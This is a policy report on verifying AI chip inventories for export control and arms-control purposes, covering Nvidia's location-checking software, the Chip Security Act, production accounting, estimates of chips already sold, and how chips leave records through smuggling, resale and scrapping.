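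### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software

Nvidia now has a working system that combines attestation with location checks. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated the technology as an optional software update. The software estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia released the service, called Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. Converge Digest (2026) reported that it was free for customers with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, successive generations of Nvidia hardware.

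A small program that the customer installs on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia. According to CafeF, the data include power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, and are signed with the chip's certificate. Voltgrid News, again relying on Tech Times, reports that attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips. The obstacle may be Nvidia's software rather than the chips, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checking on H100s.

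On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers could then verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It did not give a start date or list the chips concerned, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for noncompliance.

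Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, but no outsider has checked that figure. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The program can help an honest customer show that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler can leave it uninstalled. Nvidia would then have to notice that it was receiving no data from chips it had sold.

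CafeF reports that Nvidia and BIS could use the system to confirm that chips are still in the data centre named on the export licence. CSET's figure of 20 miles suggests that signal delay alone can't confirm this. Other data about the server and its network may help, but much of it comes from equipment the operator controls.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks for exported chips. The original bill called for location verification within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

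The revised bill would let the Commerce Department choose what kind of "chip security mechanism" to require, although some reports described it as a requirement to track chips electronically. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition of the term, which includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year to require a mechanism. ZDNet Korea reports that the department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

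Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects to the word "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so she wants random or short-notice visits. Nuclear inspectors already have short-notice access under the Additional Protocol. The bill's wording doesn't rule out surprise audits, so much would depend on the rules the Commerce Department writes.

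By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported from unnamed sources that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad.

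Even if the act works well, it will not produce a complete declaration of the world's AI chips. The text that Rehman quotes covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It doesn't cover American chips that stay in the United States or Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. An agreement between the two countries would need rules for both kinds of chip.

### Cost, privacy and backdoors

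The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible, but he had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision in November to require its own tool is better evidence that basic location checks are feasible, though it leaves open whether they would withstand an attack by a state.

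The estimated cost of remote checks is modest. Transformer cites IAPS research that puts the firmware update at less than $1 million and the number of new landmark servers at 100 to 500, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS in 2027. Using existing cloud servers, as the demonstration on H100s did with Google's, would be cheaper still. Sending people to look at chips that don't respond would cost more, and Avellar warns that on-site inspections are too expensive to be routine.

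Supporters respond to privacy concerns by saying that a signal-delay check reveals only a rough location and does not access the customer's data. This is a good answer when the check only exchanges a random number and a signature. Fleet Intelligence collects more, and a record of power use could give Nvidia some idea of when a customer's chips were busy. A treaty body could avoid this problem by collecting only the signed replies.

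The dispute over backdoors is partly about trust. China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to Chinese systems, and Nvidia has denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. Nvidia says its monitoring program is open source and can only observe. Tom's Hardware concludes that Nvidia could not use the program to switch off a smuggled chip even if it found one.

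The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, claims that the law "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. A company could still add one voluntarily, so a foreign buyer would need a way to check that the chip didn't have one.

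Some critics also fear that tracking will drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which limited the risk at the time. If customers switched, a registry built around Nvidia's keys would cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

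## Counting chips at the factory and reconstructing the stock already sold

Location checks and sampling both start from a list of declared chips. To check whether the list is complete, inspectors need a separate figure for how many chips exist. They could count new chips at the factory, much as American inspectors counted missiles leaving Votkinsk. The legacy stock, chips made and sold before any registry began, is harder to count because inspectors would have to reconstruct it from old records.

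### From wafer to server

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 cm across. Over several months, the factory builds the same circuit on the wafer dozens of times, and each copy is called a die. Probes test every die before a saw cuts the wafer apart. The working dies go to a packaging plant, which adds stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The plant tests the finished packages, and other companies often build them into servers.

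A wafer is an item, because it carries its own number and the factory records a test result for each position on it. A loose die is more like a fuel pellet, because only paperwork connects it with its wafer unless the factory has already written a number into the die's fuses. The clearest point to begin item accounting is the final test, when the package first works as a complete chip and the manufacturer can record its serial number and public key together.

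Before that point, an outsider has to estimate:

working dies = wafers started × candidate dies per wafer × yield

For example, a factory that starts 50,000 wafers a year, with 60 candidate dies on each, makes 3 million candidates a year. Sixty is about right for a die as large as the H100's. If inspectors know only that 70% of the candidates work, give or take 2 percentage points, the factory made between 2.04 and 2.16 million working dies. The estimate could be off by 60,000 dies in either direction, enough to fill 7,500 eight-chip servers.

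Inspectors would find it hard to determine the yield from outside, because manufacturers treat it as a trade secret and it usually improves as engineers get used to a new process. Whether a die counts as working is also partly a commercial decision. Nvidia sells the H100 with some of its processing units switched off, so a die with a few defects can still pass. A die that fails the standard for one product may be good enough for a cheaper one, or for a government willing to accept lower quality.

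A dishonest operator could exploit this the way a reprocessing plant might exploit its waste figures. If it recorded 60,000 good dies as rejects, the reported yield would fall from 70% to 68%, which wouldn't look strange.

But rejected dies are much easier to count than plutonium in waste. In this example, the records would show 960,000 rejects while the bins held only 900,000. The operator could make up the difference with 60,000 blank pieces of silicon, but inspectors who examined 48 randomly chosen rejects would have a 95% chance of picking at least one blank. The factory would have to keep its rejects until inspectors had counted them, and let inspectors see how it tests dies.

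The balance then no longer depends on the yield, because every candidate die has to end up as either a good die or a reject. Unlike a reprocessing plant, a chip factory can have an exact total, so the 60,000 is uncertain only for people who don't have permission to count at the factory.

Fuel fabrication involves a similar change, from loose pellets to numbered assemblies. But a fuel factory can recycle rejected pellets because their uranium is still good, and each time it does, it has more material to measure. Nobody can repair a bad die, so rejects only have to be counted once. A stolen die is also useless until someone packages it, usually with memory.

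### Checking the count against memory and packaging

Continuing the illustration, the factory sends its 2.1 million good dies to a packaging plant:

| Step | Dies or packages |
|---|---|
| Candidate dies on 50,000 wafers | 3,000,000 |
| Rejected at the wafer test | 900,000 |
| Sent for packaging | 2,100,000 |
| Failed in packaging or at the final test | 50,000 |
| Finished accelerators | 2,050,000 |

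Inspectors can compare these numbers with the memory makers' records. If each package takes five stacks of memory, as an H100 does, the plant should have used 10.5 million stacks. If the memory makers delivered 10.8 million and the plant still has 200,000 in storage, 100,000 stacks are unaccounted for. That is enough for 20,000 accelerators, so the plant would have to show that it had broken or returned those stacks. An operator who wanted to hide accelerators would have to falsify the memory makers' records as well as the plant's.

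Packaging capacity sets a looser limit. A plant whose machines can finish 2.2 million packages a year can't have made 3 million in a year, even if that is the estimate from wafer figures.

Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which TSMC makes, is a real example. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates chip sales, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, based on the packaging capacity TSMC had allocated to Amazon. Epoch considers the forecast consistent with Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million chips over 2024 and 2025. Epoch's model based on the size of Amazon's data centres gave 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Packaging capacity was the better guide here, but one successful forecast is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

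Only a few companies would have to share their production records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, states that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce high-bandwidth memory and that TSMC dominates the packaging of frontier AI chips. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns against building superintelligent AI, recommends monitoring memory and die production and every later step up to server assembly. It adds that only two or three plants probably run the five-nanometre process used for most AI chips. Monitoring memory production would fail, however, for a state that made its own memory or had stockpiled it before monitoring began.

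### The dies that reached Huawei

A factory can count its chips correctly and still not know who receives them. China's Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

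In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported officials' claims that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C over 2024 and 2025. The 910C uses two dies, so these chips required about 1.9 million dies. By number alone, TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all of Huawei's AI chips for those two years.

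Inspectors at TSMC's gate would probably have noticed nothing wrong, because TSMC's accounts could have listed every die, in the right quantity, under the name of a paying customer. Counting packages at TSMC would not have helped either if another company did the packaging.

Inspectors would have needed to follow the dies to expose the false customer. They could have asked Sophgo to show them the finished products, or compared the circuit design with Huawei's earlier chips. A chip registry could also match shipments against receipts for the designer, the packaging plant and the server maker, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. If 2 million dies went to a designer and no servers containing them were registered, somebody would have to explain where the dies were. The scheme was actually exposed because the chip itself still showed who had made it.

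### How many chips have already been sold

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, companies have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners. They divide the other 4.5 million into 1.12 million with Chinese owners and 3.36 million with other owners.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* says that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (a measure of computing power, not a count of chips). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership gives about 0.85 million for CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, and 0.55 million for Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The three figures add up to about 15.7 million.

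| Owner at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

A registry lists physical chips, and their number can differ widely from the number of H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents are about 520,000 physical chips, while Huawei's 450,000 chips from 2024 equal 180,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who looked for 20.2 million serial numbers would therefore have the wrong total.

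Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reports a newer Epoch estimate of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, an increase of 40,000. The increase may come from the smaller Chinese chip designer Cambricon, whose sales in 2024 and 2025 came to about 35,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that Epoch had located the data centres housing 15% of the world total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its coverage at an estimated 44% by September 2026, across 86 sites.

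The total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of that total must have been added that year, or more than a million H100-equivalents a month. If sales merely continued at that rate, every month without a registry would add another million to the legacy stock.

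### How Epoch gets its numbers, and how wrong they may be

Epoch estimates chip sales rather than counting chips. For Nvidia, it divides the company's reported revenue among the different models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a useful check on the results in late 2025, when he said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. He counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell package separately, so the second figure means 3 million packages.

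| Sold through October 2025, outside China | Huang's figure | Epoch's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million |
| Total | 7 million | 6.84 million |

The totals are only about 2% apart, but this is partly luck, because the model was too high for Hopper and too low for Blackwell. The errors cancel less well in computing power, because a Blackwell has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Measured that way, the model's total is about 850,000 H100-equivalents below Huang's.

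Nvidia is also the easiest company to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other companies. They leave out smaller manufacturers and do not subtract chips that owners have since retired. They also exclude unsold chips, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's inventory at $21 billion at the end of 2025.

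The ownership figures require further estimation. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers bring in roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and what each company spends on equipment. It assigned 21% to Microsoft in 2025, for example, and about 13% to Meta. "Traced" is therefore too strong a word for the 15.7 million, because Epoch has a good idea of how much computing power Microsoft bought but hasn't followed any particular chip to a Microsoft building.

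Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They give no calculation, so this is best treated as a guess. The true figure also depends on how many chips smugglers have moved to China, which Epoch estimates separately.

### Building an opening inventory

A treaty body could do much better than Epoch because it could ask for serial numbers. It would first want the manufacturer's sales ledger, which lists each chip and its first buyer. That buyer is often a company such as Dell or Supermicro, which puts the chip in a server and sells the server. The treaty body would then need the server maker's ledger to identify the next buyer.

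Customs records can show that a shipment entered a country, and the exporting country usually has a matching record. But these records tend to describe goods by type and value, so they may not show which chips the shipment contained. A chip that never crosses a border after its final sale leaves no import record.

Warranty claims and firmware logs are more recent than sales records. A claim links a serial number to a customer on a given date, and a firmware log can show that a chip was still running last month. Someone hiding chips can avoid making claims and keep the chips offline, so these records are best for finding chips that honest owners forgot to declare.

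Only the owners can say where all the chips already sold are now, so their declarations would form the main part of the inventory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that governments make reporting compulsory and check the reports against distributors' sales and financial records. Officials could also interview technicians who build data centres.

In an invented example of this matching, a manufacturer's ledger contains 5 million serial numbers. Owners declare 4.7 million of them, and records of returns and destruction cover another 120,000. Firmware logs show that 100,000 of the remaining 180,000 were running recently at companies that officials can visit, which leaves 80,000 chips.

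Some of the 80,000 missing chips will have broken and been thrown away, and others may be in a secret data centre. The inspectors can't tell which, but they have the serial number of every missing chip. Extra chips from somewhere else wouldn't cancel out the missing ones, as a gain can cancel out a loss in a plutonium account. If one of the missing chips later turned up in a repair shop, inspectors would recognise it and could ask where it had been.

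Inspectors can also check an owner's total against its electricity use, at least at sites they know about. CoreWeave reported 250,000 accelerators and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Its additions that year averaged 1,472 watts per accelerator, including a share of the servers and networking. Epoch separately estimated 1,454 watts from the server's specifications, about 1% lower. For 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity but no count, and Epoch used similar figures for newer chips to estimate that it was running about 497,000 accelerators by December. An inspector could multiply a site's declared count by the watts per accelerator and check whether the result accounts for the power the site draws.

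The IAEA has to start from a report written by the state it is inspecting. But Nvidia's ledger would provide an independent check on the company's chips in a country such as Malaysia, though a much less independent check on the United States, where the company is based.

### What the MIRI draft would require

The most detailed proposal for dealing with chips already sold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist and describe its numerical limits as best guesses.

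The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find all such clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

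By the same deadline, the state would submit a register of its chips to a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, how they are connected, and their serial numbers "where available". The state would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would normally require the body's approval and 14 days' notice, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would stay on the register until the body had certified their destruction.

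The draft defines an H100-equivalent using 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch uses 8-bit. It takes 62 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips to exceed 16 H100s by Epoch's measure, but only 46 by the draft's. However, each Siyuan 590 has as much memory as an H100, so under the memory rule 17 of them would count as a covered cluster whichever measure is used.

The threshold also makes it harder to balance the register against production, because groups of 16 or fewer H100s can legally stay off the register. If honest owners held 2% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents this way, the register would be about 400,000 short, and a state that had hidden 50,000 could claim they were part of the gap. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to evade the rule, but states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips.

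According to the notes on the book's website, the drafters considered registering every such chip but decided against it, partly because they did not expect many to be unaccounted for. They may be right, but nobody could confirm it without a list. Registering the small groups without moving them would close most of the gap but would involve many more owners.

The notes also discuss a staged approach, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could then start with the sites that are easiest to confirm, but the drafters object that states would have more time to hide the smaller sites.

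The draft relies on tracking the production of new chips through the narrow supply chain, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that it would halt production at any factory that nobody could track. If monitoring proved impossible, the website's fallback is to ban all production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they made only other products.

Most of this monitoring would take place in Taiwan, which China claims as its own and which might not be able to sign an agreement. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

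### Chips made in China

Outsiders know much less about AI chips that Chinese companies design and Chinese factories make. Huawei doesn't publish its production figures. Epoch AI collected estimates of its 2025 output from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department:

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
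| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |

The highest total is four times the lowest. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which could explain part of the difference. Epoch mostly followed SemiAnalysis, whose work was the most detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow because it assumes SemiAnalysis is roughly right. A total of 200,000 chips would fall far below the interval even if they were all the more powerful 910C.

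The error affects the whole Chinese total. Estimates like these for Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 account for about 710,000 of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch assigned to Chinese companies.

Cambricon is more open because it is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. Its annual report says that it made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. These totals include small chips for other uses. Epoch estimated the number of small chips from their revenue and subtracted it to get about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Foreign inspectors would have published figures to check, but they would still need to visit the factory to confirm them.

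The usual checks on inputs are weaker in China. Many proposals would track extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only by the Dutch company ASML, but SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes chips such as the Siyuan 590 with older machines because ASML has never been allowed to send it an EUV system. Imported memory is a better check for now because Huawei has relied on it, but this check will become less useful as Chinese firms learn to make their own memory.

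Inspectors inside SMIC could count wafers, dies and rejects as easily as at TSMC, but China would have to let them in and would presumably want the same access in return. Google doesn't disclose how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it has. Epoch estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and Chinese officials may have little better evidence.

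## How chips leave the record through resale, smuggling, failure and scrapping

An operator's list of AI chips goes out of date whenever a chip leaves the building. Operators sell old chips, return faulty ones to the manufacturer and scrap others, and thieves and smugglers take some. An inspector has to decide whether each missing chip went to its recorded destination.

### One operator's year

Suppose an operator keeps this ledger for a year:

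| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 100,000 |
| New chips received | +20,000 |
| Sold | −5,000 |
| Returned to the manufacturer as faulty | −2,000 |
| Replacements received | +1,900 |
| Destroyed | −3,000 |
| Book inventory | 111,900 |

At the end of the year, the staff scan every chip in the building. They can't find 120 of the chips on the list, and they find 15 that aren't on it. The physical inventory is therefore 111,795 chips, 105 fewer than the books show.

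A plutonium account would give inspectors only that net figure, the material unaccounted for (MUF). With serial numbers, inspectors can ask where each of the 120 missing chips went and where each of the 15 extra ones came from.

The 15 extra chips may have an innocent explanation. If a technician installs a replacement, sends back the faulty chip and forgets to update the list, the scan will show one missing serial number and one unlisted chip. The manufacturer can confirm whether it received the old chips. But the extra chips could also come from a stock that the operator never declared, in which case all 120 missing chips would still need an explanation. The net gap is 105 in both cases. If the operator had lost 120 chips and brought in 120 undeclared ones, the net gap would be zero, but there would be 240 discrepancies to explain.

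The 135 discrepancies are about 0.12% of the operator's chips. At the same rate, a registry of 10 million chips would produce about 12,000 discrepancies a year. If each took half a day to investigate, that would be 6,000 days of work, or roughly 27 full-time staff. Repair records would explain many of the discrepancies, but some chips would never be found.

The scan tests only whether the 111,900 chips that should be in the building are there. The ledger records another 10,000 chips as having left, and the scan can't show whether those entries are true. An operator who wanted to divert 1,000 chips would therefore do better to record them as sold or destroyed than to let them show up as missing.

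### Sales, leases, bankruptcy and theft

A legal sale leaves an invoice and shipping documents. A registry could also require the buyer to report the serial numbers, so that 5,000 chips leaving one account would have to appear in others. This check works only if the buyer is genuine.

In an American indictment unsealed in November 2025, prosecutors allege that the owners of a Florida company called Janford Realtor used it as a front to buy Nvidia accelerators and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in any property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Two shipments took 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved ten supercomputers with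 H100s and 50 separate H200s. The alleged scheme relied on false paperwork and fake contracts, so a registry that accepted documents without visiting the buyer would probably not have caught it.

Chips can also leave in small numbers as part of larger deals. C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese government records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS 2026). The chips cost $1.7 million in total and were part of contracts worth millions of dollars.

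Leasing can leave it unclear who should declare a chip, because one company may own it, another may house it and a third may use it. If each assumes another has declared the chip, it won't be on the register, and if two declare it, the register will count it twice. A registry could avoid this by requiring whoever physically holds the chip to declare it, but inspectors still wouldn't know who was using it. Until recently, Chinese firms could use Nvidia's most advanced processors through data centres and cloud services abroad, as Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) notes.

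In a bankruptcy, the people who kept the records may lose their jobs before anyone has checked the records. The administrator may sell the equipment in lots described by type and value, and lenders may take chips that served as collateral. Managers could sell chips to a friendly company shortly before the collapse and blame the missing chips on the confusion. A treaty could require the administrator to check every serial number against the records before selling anything, though creditors would wait longer for their money.

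A theft leaves a police report and perhaps an insurance claim, but a dishonest owner can file both for chips it has secretly sold. In the example, stolen chips would be among the 120 missing ones. Marking their serial numbers as stolen would help only if someone later sent one for repair or connected it to the manufacturer's servers.

### Warranty returns and spare parts

Warranty returns are easier to check because the manufacturer has its own record. In the example, that record should show 2,000 chips received from the operator and 1,900 sent back. The manufacturer may have refunded the other 100 or not yet replaced them. If a returned chip still works well enough, the manufacturer can also read the number fused into the silicon.

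An operator could fake a return by sending back a dead chip with a good chip's label on it. If the manufacturer checked only the label, both companies would record the good chip as returned while the operator still had it. The manufacturer would therefore need to check the silicon itself, at least in a random sample of returns.

Chips can also drop out of the records during repairs. Technicians often take working parts from a broken server to repair others. If two of a server's eight accelerator modules are dead and the operator records the whole server as scrap, the six working modules disappear from the ledger, much as Millstone's two fuel rods disappeared from its records. A chip ledger therefore has to list each module separately and record every time a technician moves one.

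### How many chips fail or retire in a year

Operators rarely publish how many of their chips fail. The best-known public figures come from Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty H100s and another 72 to the H100s' memory.

If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. A fault in one accelerator can stop a job running on thousands, but a restart or reset may be enough to get it working again, and the same chip can cause several interruptions. The share of chips that fail permanently is probably well below 9%, although Meta's log doesn't show how far below. The 2,000 returns in the example are a little under 2% of the operator's chips.

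An operator who wanted to hide chips could exploit this uncertainty. For the operator in the example, each additional percentage point of claimed failures would account for about 1,100 chips, and inspectors couldn't tell from the rate alone whether the claim was true. But they could ask to see every dead chip, and a registry could keep each one listed until the operator produced it.

Many chips will leave service because they are out of date, even though they still work. The useful lives that companies assume in their accounts give a rough idea of when. From January 2025, Meta assumed five and a half years for most of its servers, while Amazon cut its figure for some equipment from six years to five. Companies spread the cost of a server over this period, but they can keep using it or sell it afterwards.

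If AI chips do last five or six years, the ones sold in 2025 will leave service in about 2030 or 2031. Companies bought so many chips in 2025 that more than a million H100-equivalents could then leave service each month. Inspectors would have far more sales and scrapping to check than they would today.

### What would prove that a chip is gone

Under the IAEA's standard agreement, safeguards on nuclear material end only when the agency determines that the material has been used up, is too diluted to be useful, or has become "practicably irrecoverable", so a plant can't end them just by throwing material away. If a plant stores waste because it can't recover the plutonium for the time being, the waste leaves the plant's inventory but stays under safeguards. Spent fuel in a deep underground repository also stays under safeguards, since a state could dig it up again.

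A chip that an operator throws away whole can still be recovered. A repair shop may be able to replace a failed power component, and a chip that is too slow for one owner may still be useful to another. Once the die has been broken into pieces, nobody can make the chip work again. Chips therefore have a clearer end point than plutonium, which remains plutonium in the waste and may be recoverable, depending on its concentration and how much a state is willing to spend.

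The usual evidence for scrapped electronics is a certificate from a recycling company that lists the serial numbers it received. The operator pays the recycler, and once everything is in pieces there is little left to compare with the list. Better proof would take four steps:

1. An inspector confirms the chip's identity by remote attestation. If the chip is too badly damaged to reply, the manufacturer tries to read its fused number or examines the package.
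2. The inspector, or a camera that the operator can't tamper with, watches that same chip go into a machine that breaks up the die.
3. The inspector examines some of the fragments.
4. The registry marks the chip's serial number and key as destroyed.

Inspectors have to choose their sample before the shredding starts. If 300 of the 3,000 chips on the example's destruction list were decoys, checking 30 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 30 were decoys, inspectors would have to check 286 for the same chance. Someone would have to guard the whole batch between the check and the shredder so that the operator couldn't swap the chips.

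The fourth step gives the registry another chance to discover a false certificate. If a device later signs a message with the key of a chip certified as destroyed, either the chip survived or someone copied its key beforehand. But the registry will learn this only if the device goes online.

### Dummy servers and switched labels

The largest American smuggling case shows the risk of inspectors relying on labels. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Prosecutors allege at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

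When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers, which were non-working physical replicas. They allegedly used thousands of dummies during the scheme. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, dates that inspection to December 2025. It adds that the defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its servers.

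One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges. The company is not a defendant.

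A nuclear inspector would call each dummy server a gross defect. If nearly every server in the warehouse was a dummy, opening one at random and testing an accelerator inside would very probably have exposed the scheme. Reading more stickers would not have helped, and neither would remote checks on servers that were supposedly still in their boxes.

The sticker trick may not have been new. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House of Representatives committee cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site. It found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other equipment.

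Switching labels can also disguise a real accelerator. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, describes what an undercover agent saw at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. Two workers were covering Nvidia's labels with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. The boxes also got new serial numbers and the description "Adapter Group". One worker told the undercover agent that the changes were for "export purposes".

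After officials removed the goods, the smugglers waiting for them thought the undercover agent had stolen them. They agreed to pay him $1 million to get the goods back, but insisted on an inspection first. Six people opened every box and checked the contents against a list with photographs of both the original and the altered labels, which was a more careful check than an audit based on stickers.

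Officials detained about $30 million worth of equipment in all, including 91 boards with eight H200s each, 20 A100 boards and 23 boards that agents could not identify because their labels had been altered. The smugglers' list included 43 A100 modules, the same number as the 20 identified and 23 unidentified boards combined, so the smugglers probably knew what the 23 were. A register based on printed labels would have lost track of these boards, but relabelling would not have changed a number fused into the silicon.

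In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a smuggling case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure". Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported the arrest of a California company owner accused of smuggling $300 million worth of servers. By November, American authorities had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

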